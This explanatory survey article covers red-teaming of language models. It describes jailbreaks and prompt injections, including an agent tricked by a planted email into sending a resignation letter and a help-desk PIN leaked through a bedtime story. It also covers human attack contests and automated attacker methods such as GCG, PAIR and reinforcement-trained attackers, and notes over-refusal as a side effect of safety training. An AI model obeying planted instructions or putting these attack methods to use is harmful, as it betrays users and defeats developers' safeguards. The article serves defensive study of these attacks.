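# Red-teaming and retraining language models: the limits of teaching refusal of known attacks

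## Refusal training, jailbreaks and the cycle of attack and repair

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures before others do. Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to look for inputs that make a model break its rules. People write some of these inputs, and other language models write the rest. The company then trains its model to resist the attacks that worked, and the testers attack it again. People disagree about whether this routine can protect a model against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and the answer depends a good deal on how a model comes to refuse anything at all.

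### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a developer feeds a language model a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The model can then continue almost any document. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. If it is given the opening of a scam email, it will probably finish the email, because pretraining doesn't teach it which requests to refuse.

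Developers add that afterwards, using examples and rewards. People, or other models following written guidelines, write example conversations in which the assistant behaves as the developer wants, and further training makes such replies more likely. Some of these conversations contain a disallowed request followed by a refusal or by the safe part of an answer. For example, someone who asks how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products is told which products not to mix, but isn't given a recipe. In training with rewards, the model writes several replies to the same request, a person or a model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the replies that scored well. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and a second model learns to predict their choices so that it can score replies in bulk.

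Examples show a model what a refusal looks like, but rewards are better at teaching it which requests to refuse, because a grader can penalise refusing a harmless request as readily as complying with a harmful one. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of 129 papers on attacking generative models, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that a model can wrongly refuse because of the word "kill". They call this "overkill", though "over-refusal" is the more common term, and attribute it to safety training that favours harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness.

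Refusal training produces a tendency to refuse that is spread across the model's weights, not a list of forbidden requests that anyone could check. The model is trained on a finite number of disallowed requests and has to generalize from them to whatever users type. Attackers look for inputs where it generalizes badly.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the user, who might set the request inside a story or translate it into a rare language.

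A prompt injection is an input that overrides higher-priority instructions. A company that builds an application on a language model usually writes standing instructions for it, which rank above what the user types. But the model receives the standing instructions, the user's messages, and any web page or email it opens as text in the same context. It has to identify which text has authority, and it can get this wrong. In a direct injection, the user types the input, typically to get round the application's standing instructions. An indirect injection targets the user through material the model reads.

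OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an indirect attack on a browser agent, a model that clicks and types in a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI's attacker model, a language model that writes attacks, planted an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as an instruction and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

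Refusing is enough against a jailbreak, where only the attacker is waiting for the answer, but it would not have been enough here. An agent that stopped after reading the planted email would have saved the user's job but failed at the task, and anyone able to send an email could have stopped its work the same way. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the task. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which covers a later and stronger attacker model, describes training in which the defender models earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. OpenAI also warns that a model can look safer simply because it refuses more or has become less capable. A fall in successful attacks therefore means little without a measure of how many legitimate tasks the model still completes.

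### The cycle of attack and repair

The routine is to find attacks, judge which succeeded, retrain the model, and test it again. For example, a shop's help-desk assistant might have standing instructions that contain a PIN, 4921, and forbid it to reveal the number to anyone.

A tester asks for the PIN, and the assistant refuses. The tester then asks for a bedtime story about a character who opens a safe with the same number, and the assistant writes one that includes the PIN, 4921. This is a direct prompt injection, because the rule came from the standing instructions and the user typed the attack. Real attacks can be just as simple in outline. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that outside testers used "visual synonyms" to get sexually explicit pictures past the defences of the company's DALL-E image generators,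 and that OpenAI reinforced the defences before release.

Next, someone has to decide whether the attack worked. A program that searches the reply for a PIN's four digits would miss a PIN that the assistant spelled out in words or gave backwards. Judging whether a reply breaks a real rule is harder still. Lin and colleagues record that some researchers look for stock phrases of refusal such as "I am sorry", while others ask a language model to judge the reply. Two teams can therefore report different figures for the same replies. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, staff compare the testers' findings with the company's policies, and where no policy applies they must decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model. For instance, testers of the voice model GPT-4o found it replying in an imitation of the user's voice, which people would be unlikely to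 think of forbidding in advance.

To retrain the assistant, the developer pairs the bedtime-story request with a better reply, one that tells the story but leaves out the real number, or rewards replies that keep the secret. The training data must also include ordinary requests. A customer who wants to change a forgotten PIN should get help, but training on attacks alone could teach the assistant to refuse whenever the word "PIN" comes up.

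The last step is to replay the old attack, try others that the developer kept out of training, and check that the customer with the forgotten PIN still gets an answer. Developers automate much of this. For DALL-E 3, Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like those its testers had used. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused or sufficiently rewritten them. Such tests are easy to repeat, but their attacks resemble the testers' prompts, so a good score is little evidence of how the system would handle other kinds of attack.

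The cycle of attack and repair now runs quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its attacker model had found a new class of prompt injections against its browser agent. The company said it had already trained a new version of the agent on such attacks, giving priority to those the agent was failing to resist, and released it to every user. Training against a known class of attack can greatly reduce its success rate. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that attacks it calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had trained each release since GPT-5.3 against progressively stronger attackers, but several releases separate the two models, so other improvements may account for part of the drop.

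### Attack success rate

Percentages like these are attack success rates: the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack works. Lin and colleagues give the usual formula,

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(Qᵢ)

where D is the set of test attacks, |D| is the number of attacks in it, and I(Qᵢ) is 1 if the model complies with attack Qᵢ and 0 if it does not. The measure is not peculiar to AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, the transcript of a book launch, the security scholar Micah Zenko mentions US government testers who tried to smuggle fake guns and explosives through airport screening and got through on 67 of 70 attempts. That is a success rate of 96% per attempt.

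An attacker's chance of success rises quickly with the number of tries. Suppose the help-desk assistant reveals its PIN on 5% of attempts. If the tries are independent, the chance that ten all fail is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so an attacker with ten tries gets the PIN about 40% of the time.

Real tries are seldom independent, and this can lower the chance of a leak over repeated tries. If five of a hundred help desks leak on every attempt and the other ninety-five never leak, the rate per attempt is again 5%, but ten tries at each desk still produce leaks at only five of them. A rate of 5% per attempt is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to 40% over ten tries, and with more than 40% if the attacker learns from each refusal.

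OpenAI reports GPT-Red's results both per scenario and per attack. Against GPT-5.1, in a replica of an earlier red-teaming challenge, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side made, so the gap may reflect the number of attempts as well as skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is measured per attack and is 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in two thousand. Even at that low rate, a program that made a thousand independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

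### What counts as a new attack

Suppose the retraining worked and the assistant no longer leaks its PIN in bedtime stories. The tester then asks for a stage play in which an actor reads the number aloud. This is a new wording of a known strategy, fiction. A strategy is the way an attack gets round the rules, whatever words it uses. If the tester asks for the play in a rare language, and training had covered fiction and rare languages only separately, the attack is a new combination of known strategies. A new strategy is one that training did not cover at all. Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks were presumably an example when they first appeared. The name suggests an input that imitates a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

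An assistant that resists a jailbreak framed as a stage play has learned to recognize more than a particular phrase. But it may have learned only to be wary of fiction, so this test doesn't show whether it would resist other kinds of attack. Claims that a model resists "new" attacks are common, and their strength depends heavily on whether the developer tested new versions of a known kind of attack or new kinds.

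Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how attacks are classified. Lin and colleagues sort attack strategies into four families according to the feature of the model that they exploit, and one family covers both the model's reasoning and its command of many languages. Under that scheme, a trick that exploits reasoning belongs to a familiar family for a model trained on foreign-language attacks, though a finer scheme would count it as a new strategy. An attack can also be missing from a model's training but already known to other people. OpenAI makes a stronger claim of novelty for the attacker it used on the browser agent, saying that it produced strategies that had appeared in neither the company's human red-teaming nor outside reports.

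### Where red-teaming came from

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for the army's own forces and red for the enemy's. Zenko, in The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, instead traces it to the Soviet Red Army and the war-gaming of the 1960s. On either account, the practice took shape in the United States during the Cold War, at places like the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that ran simulations for the government. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) broadened the term to include devil's advocates and other authorised critics as well as mock enemies, all of whom challenge an organisation's plans and assumptions from within. Majumdar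 and colleagues complain that AI developers have kept only a narrow part of this practice, the search for flaws in existing models.

The cycle of attack and repair has a discouraging history in computer security. In the 1960s several people began to share one computer from separate terminals, which raised the question of whether one user could get at another's secrets. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that a panel told the US Air Force in 1972 that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get round a system's controls, and that patching the holes was probably futile. The officer who commissioned the study had served on such teams. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) describes finding serious weaknesses within hours or days in every system he helped to test. After the manufacturer of one system, Multics, corrected every flaw the team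 had reported, the team broke in again through a flaw the corrections had introduced. New testers also tended to find new holes after earlier teams had found all they could. In 1994 *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, by Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, described "penetrate and patch" as an early approach that had mostly proved unending.

A software patch closes the specific hole its author had in mind, whereas retraining a model changes the same weights that handle every other input. Training it to refuse a jailbreak framed as a bedtime story may therefore also protect against one framed as a stage play, but it may disturb some behaviour that nobody thought to test.

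## How human red-teamers find attacks

A developer can train a model only against attacks it knows about. The attacks that human testers find depend on who the testers are, which version of the model they can access and what the developer asks them to look for.

### Choosing the testers and setting their task

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff begin by working out what harm could come from a new model, who might cause it and who might suffer it. They then look for outside experts in those areas. For GPT-4 the priorities included natural science and cybersecurity, while experience with misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. The recruits may be individual specialists, academic groups or companies that sell red-teaming, and they can add to the list of risks once they start work.

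OpenAI also chooses which version of the model its red-teamers attack. An early version without safety measures shows what the model is capable of, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. A version close to release shows which attacks still work. Some testers use the ordinary product. Others get programmatic access, which lets them send prompts by script, or a page that displays several replies side by side.

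An earlier exercise at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, relied more on the number of attackers than on their expertise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring 324 American crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. The researchers asked them to make an AI assistant "behave badly", suggested some topics and left the rest to their creativity. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, but the researchers saw none that asked for malicious code, even though the models' training data included Python. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they wanted to avoid steering people.

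Exercises differ widely in how much they steer participants. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions listed categories of harm with criteria for each, and others did not define harm. To test the effect of instructions, the researchers adapted those from five human exercises and had a language model use them to write 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the target harm both led to more successes than descriptions in between. Success rates were higher with instructions that included examples and lower with instructions that defined the harm. People may not respond to wording as a model does, but the missing code attacks suggest that they also tend to stick to attacks that the instructions bring to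 mind.

### Probing and revising

In Anthropic's exercise, each worker wrote a short plan and then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Seeing two replies gave the worker two chances to get a harmful one, and the worker's choices gave Anthropic comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at attacking the model than others. Most workers earned more by finishing more tasks, so a few wrote one request for an insult and resubmitted it many times, changing the targeted group and the insult's first letter each time. A collection of thousands of such attacks can therefore contain rather few ideas.

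In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft interviews a contestant who tied for the highest number of successful attacks in a 2025 competition. In one scenario, he had to plant text in a product description that would make a shopping agent reveal its standing instructions. His usual approach worked on every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he spent several hours rewording it without success. He then switched strategies and tested a small part of the new one first, planting a harmless request that the agent call the user by a particular name. When the agent complied, he knew that it was treating his text as a message from the user. He had a working attack within ten minutes.

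The harmless request helped because an attacker learns very little from a refusal. From the harmless request, he learned that half of the attack worked, so he could build on that half. He also recalls having Claude write more than 4,000 words of fake standing instructions for another attack, so some of what researchers count as human red-teaming is partly machine-written.

### Judging and handing over the results

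Anthropic's workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by those ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues then had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49, which is still modest.

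Judging whether an attack succeeded is difficult partly because it can take specialist knowledge. A reviewer who isn't a chemist can't tell whether a recipe for a drug would work. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with false claims about unfamiliar countries, which an annotator may accept as plausible. Automated judges don't solve the problem. The researchers applied eight of them to the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. A human annotator counted 4.2% of attacks on Llama-2 as successful and 5.0% on Llama-3. One automated judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so their results differed on which model was safer. The second judge had counted some refusals as successes because they mentioned bombs.

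A typical finding from OpenAI's testers contains the prompt and the reply, the type of risk, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for the rating, Ahmad and colleagues write. Some findings lead to new tests. When testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns data into strings of letters and digits, OpenAI began to study whether one model could encode a message for another to read.

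### Public competitions

Developers can also offer prizes and let anyone try to attack their models. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for the large AI developers, runs such contests in an online arena. Two of them have produced the largest published collections of human attacks on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second.

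| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | direct and indirect | indirect only |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the 2025 contest, participants attacked agents without knowing which model was behind each one. The agents had simulated tools and specific rules that participants tried to make them break. An agent acting as a medical clerk, for example, was not to reveal one patient's records to another. An AI judge gave quick verdicts, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes heard appeals. Most of the prize money was for the number and speed of successful attacks. Gray Swan's contest page, *agent red teaming*, also lists $10,000 for examples of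 over-refusal.

Every model failed at least once in every scenario, and about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues also report success rates per session, which were 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct attacks. But Croft's contestant found indirect injections much harder. The two kinds of attack were used in different scenarios and may have attracted different people, so the gap in rates doesn't show which is easier.

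The researchers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one try per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they worked in nearly all scenarios for most models. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. The attacks were static, so the red-teamers had no chance to adapt them to the new targets.

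The second contest was harder because contestants had to plant text that made the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. In one scenario, an email assistant had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary it gave the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions while a language model scored the reply. Contestants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. The organisers also asked developers to switch off their extra filters. But contestants could not follow up within a conversation, so the results don't cover attacks that build over several turns.

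Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate per attempt, contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%), after about 12,000 attempts. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models to test whether an attack found on one works on another. The 44 attacks that came from Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Some of this is selection, since an attack that gets past the strongest model has already passed the hardest test, and contestants could reuse a successful idea on other models. Still, a developer with a strong model can't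 build a useful set of attacks by collecting them from weak ones.

Gray Swan relaunched its arena in October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a new indirect-injection contest offers $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, more than seven times the earlier contest's pool. New scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November. Gray Swan also runs private contests in which vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

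### What people add to automated search

An automated search needs a goal and a way to score progress towards it. People can notice a problem nobody was looking for, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o imitated the user's voice. They can also use knowledge of medicine, law or a region's politics to judge replies. For example, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

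People also come up with new strategies, though a few people come up with many of them. Staff at Anthropic, who knew the company's models well, attacked them informally and found that a model asked to play a malevolent character would produce offensive text. Ganguli and colleagues give this as an example of an attack missing from the data they collected from 324 paid crowdworkers.

In the second Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with its own controls. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 came from one person. Gray Swan normally forbids contestants to share jailbreaks until it has awarded the prizes, which would have slowed the template's spread to other people. Because one good template can be reused in many scenarios, the steady rise in successes against each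 model throughout the contest doesn't mean that contestants kept having new ideas.

Human testers were also early to use text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which Zou and colleagues list among the common strategies of spring 2025. In the later contest, where it was called "Fake Chain of Thought", it had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3% of attempts. It may be the strategy that OpenAI was still training against in 2026 and reported figures on that July. If so, people had been using it for more than a year by then.

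In 2024 the main argument for human testers was that their attacks were more varied. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) noted that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. That argument is weaker now that GPT-Red has outperformed human testers on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, though OpenAI cautions that this does not mean it is better than people in general. People also had to devise those scenarios, such as an email assistant that hides a deadline, and decide what would count as success.

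### Why human attacks are scarce

Prize money averaged about 10 cents per attempt in the 2025 contest and 15 cents in the later one, compared with $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation for Anthropic's crowdworkers. Prizes buy more attempts per dollar because most contestants win little or nothing. At 15 cents per attempt, a successful attack cost less than $2 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $30 against Claude Opus 4.5. These figures exclude the cost of building the scenarios, running the platform and judging the results, but prize money alone is unlikely to limit how much red-teaming a large developer can do.

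Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do red-teaming. Kahn reports that the best performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent can now mean setting up a website or forum post for it to read, which takes more technical skill. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become competent fairly quickly, and his company has responded to the smaller pool with lessons and practice challenges for beginners. According to Croft, it had already hired or contracted more than fourteen contest winners.

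Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teaming can also harm testers psychologically, because they have to think like attackers and read harmful material. They recommend mental health support and fair pay. As models improve, testers have to work harder to elicit dangerous answers and need more expertise to judge whether a sophisticated answer is dangerous.

This leaves a developer with few examples of the attacks it most needs. Only about 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, and many attacks in the contest failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company in the partnership only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Only the British and American government institutes received the full set. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model, because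 publishing stronger ones could have helped real attackers.

A contest also tests only the models available at the time. When a developer changes its model, it has to find out again which attacks work, and recruiting people for each new version takes time and money. OpenAI said it trained GPT-Red partly because human red-teaming doesn't scale, and called existing red-teaming methods a bottleneck.

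## How attacker models find attacks

A developer can rerun an attacker model on each new version of its own model for the price of the computing.

Nearly all automated methods repeat four steps: propose an attack, run it on the defender, score the reply, and use the score to choose the next attack. Suppose an attacker model is trying to get the help-desk assistant's PIN. It asks for the number directly, the assistant refuses, and the scorer gives 0. It then asks for a bedtime story about a safe, and the assistant writes the story but leaves out the number. A yes-or-no scorer would give 0 again. A graded scorer might give 0.3, from which the attacker can learn that asking for fiction comes closer to working than asking directly. Depending on the method, the program then edits a few words of one attack, revises a whole collection of attacks, or updates the attacker model's weights.

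### The first attacker models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. To generate attacks without writing them by hand, the researchers gave Gopher the start of a list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had half a million different questions. A smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%.

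The researchers then tried to raise that rate. They put successful questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, trained the attacker to imitate successful questions, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for questions that drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning worked best, with more than 40% of questions succeeding. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what someone would do if they were invisible, which tended to work. An attacker model's tendency to repeat a few strategies is called mode collapse.

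Penalizing the attacker for drifting from its original writing style reduced the problem. With a somewhat stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries. People and models still found different failures. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the attacker's first half million, so the attacker was better at finding inoffensive questions that led the chatbot to reply offensively.

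### Gradient search over tokens

The attacker in a gradient search is an optimisation program, and it needs the defender's weights. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known version, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG. It adds a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) after a disallowed request and adjusts the string until the defender is likely to start its answer by agreeing. If X is the request, S the added string and y₁ … yₘ the tokens of the agreeable opening, the program tries to minimise

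L(S) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | X, S, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

which is small when the defender gives the whole opening a high probability. A model that has begun by agreeing will often carry on and answer.

*Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) describes one round of the search. The program calculates the gradient, which estimates how L would respond to a small change at each position in the string, and uses it to shortlist promising replacement tokens for each position. The estimate is rough because swapping a whole token is a large change, so the program makes a batch of candidate strings, each with one random swap from the shortlists, tests them all on the defender and keeps the one with the lowest L.

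In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran GCG for 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or about 256,000 queries for each harmful request. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish. An attacker without the defender's weights can prepare a string on an open-weight model and try it on the defender's model, but the strings that Chao and colleagues prepared on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, worked for only 4% of requests on GPT-4.

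Language models can now improve the search algorithms as well. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that started from a library of existing attack algorithms, wrote new ones, tested them on a fixed computing budget and built on the best. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety model from OpenAI. The new algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not used in their search, compared with at most 50% for the existing algorithms.

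### Rewriting attacks in plain language

Chao and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, PAIR, which needs only the defender's replies and therefore works on commercial models. A language model writes an attack, sees the reply and its score, assesses what went wrong and tries again. Its weights stay fixed, so it learns only from the conversation so far. PAIR runs thirty such conversations in parallel with at most three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. It broke Vicuna on 88% of requests and GPT-4 on 48%, with an average of 10 and 24 queries per success, respectively. It broke Llama-2 on only 4% of requests and Claude 2 on none.

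Tree search extends this by generating several rewrites of each attempt. In TAP, a method from late 2023, the program drops off-topic rewrites, tries the rest on the defender, and branches again from those that scored best. An unproductive attempt sets the search back less because other branches remain, but the number of queries grows quickly.

### Keeping the best attack of each kind

A search for the single most effective attack tends to produce many versions of the same attack. Quality-diversity search, a technique from evolutionary computing, instead looks for the best attack of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten harm categories, such as fraud, by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling, with one attack in each of the hundred cells.

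At every step, the program picks a stored attack at random and a different target cell, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell, so a role play about planning a crime might become a misspelled request about fraud. If the rewrite is too close to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the defender answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current attack. The program keeps whichever attack drew the more unsafe answer. A trick that works in one cell can spread to others this way, and the search did worse when the researchers prevented this.

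After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored attacks worked on small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The method needs no access to weights, but the grid's two axes, which people choose, limit the variety of attacks. The program isn't directed to search for an attack style that nobody listed, because the grid has no cell for it.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same kind of search to strategies rather than wording. Each cell is labeled with a strategy and an encoding, which lets a defender sort the successful attacks by type but leaves a smaller space to search.

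### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe a version that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia built to attack the filters around language models in financial services. In each round the program sets four goals and the attacker writes twelve attacks for each. A scorer gives every attack a reward r between 0 and 1, and the program compares it with the other attacks on the same goal:

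A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

where μ is the average reward of the twelve attacks and σ their standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If one attack earns 0.8 and the other eleven earn nothing, the first gets an A of a little over 2 and the rest about −0.2. If all twelve earn nothing, the attacker learns nothing either, so a graded scorer that notices partial progress helps a good deal. Fifty rounds come to 2,400 attacks. The attacker never needs the defender's weights, and after training it can write attacks for new goals without a fresh search. It does have to be willing. The bank started from a version of an OpenAI open-weight model that someone had modified to refuse less.

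Repeating a successful attack earns as much as inventing another, so training for success alone leads back to mode collapse. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this at OpenAI by paying for difference too. They first had a language model draw up thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for a grader, such as whether the reply explains in detail how to embezzle money. The attacker then made five attempts at each goal, seeing its earlier ones as it went. Its reward for an attempt was

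R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term keeps the first attempt close to a plain example of the goal, while the difference term applies only to later attempts. The reward favors brevity because an attacker can make an old attack look original by padding it with arbitrary text. Since the terms multiply, a successful copy of an earlier attack gets a low reward, as does an original attack that fails.

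To measure difference, the program turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, removes the part that reflects the goal, and treats the rest as style. The difference term is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, so the attacker can't score well on it by alternating between two tricks. Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5.

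| What the attacker was rewarded for | Success per attempt | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 1% | 0.67 |
| Success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Success and novelty compared with earlier batches | 69% | 0.21 |
| Success at set goals and similarity to an example | 89% | 0.31 |
| The full reward, including difference in style | 79% | 0.48 |

Training with the full reward lowered the success rate by 17 points but made the attacks nearly ten times as diverse. But the success rates in the table come from a general classifier of unsafe text. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the specific goal of each attack, the full method succeeded on only about 3% of attempts. Half of the success reward had come from the general classifier, and the attacker model mostly learned to earn that half without meeting the goal. On indirect prompt injections, where meeting the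 goal was the only measure of success, the method succeeded on 35% of attempts, compared with 2% without training.

Later work confirms that training has to reward variety separately from success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a small attacker better even at goals it had not been trained on, but its successful attacks were slightly less diverse than those of the untrained model. OpenAI's GPT-Red is also trained with reinforcement learning, against defenders that are being trained at the same time.

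### Reading the literature and working from policies

Most of these programs need a person to supply strategies, as styles on a grid or hints in a prompt. AutoRedTeamer (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets them from research papers. One agent searches for papers from the past year, rates their attacks for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising ones. It also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. It tests each attack on a small set of harmful requests and reworks any that succeeds less than 30% of the time before adding it to a library. A second agent then picks attacks from the library for each request, guided by a record of which combinations have worked before.

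The library began with four attacks devised by people, and the agent added eight. Zhou and colleagues compared the system with earlier ones on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. One of the earlier systems was AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up strategies through its own trial and error.

| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model calls per request (Llama) | Model calls in preparation |
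|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 4% | 26 | none |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 5% | 762 | none |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 16% | 0% | 4 | 6,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 2% | 8 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 28% | 14 | 82 |

Rainbow Teaming does far worse on HarmBench than in its original test, which let the search end on any unsafe request within a category, whereas HarmBench fixes the request in advance. AutoRedTeamer's advantage is clearest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest target. The eight added attacks account for only part of its success, since it still broke Llama on 75% of requests with the four human attacks alone. It mostly applies known attacks quickly, so a developer who trains against the attacks in the same papers would have seen most of its strategies.

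*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, uses no strategies. The researchers give the attacker a written policy, such as a definition of privacy violations, and let it choose what to ask for. They object to testing on fixed lists of requests because a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those requests, and the better score may then reflect memorisation.

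The method relies on trying many prompts. For a test on HarmBench, the attacker wrote 1,000 prompts per request without refining any of them. Hu and colleagues tried each prompt five times on each of two small open-weight models and sent only the best thirty to the real defender. At least one of the thirty worked for 99.5% of requests on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the testing, about 10,000 replies per request, therefore happens on models that the attacker can run privately, and the defender's developer sees only thirty queries.

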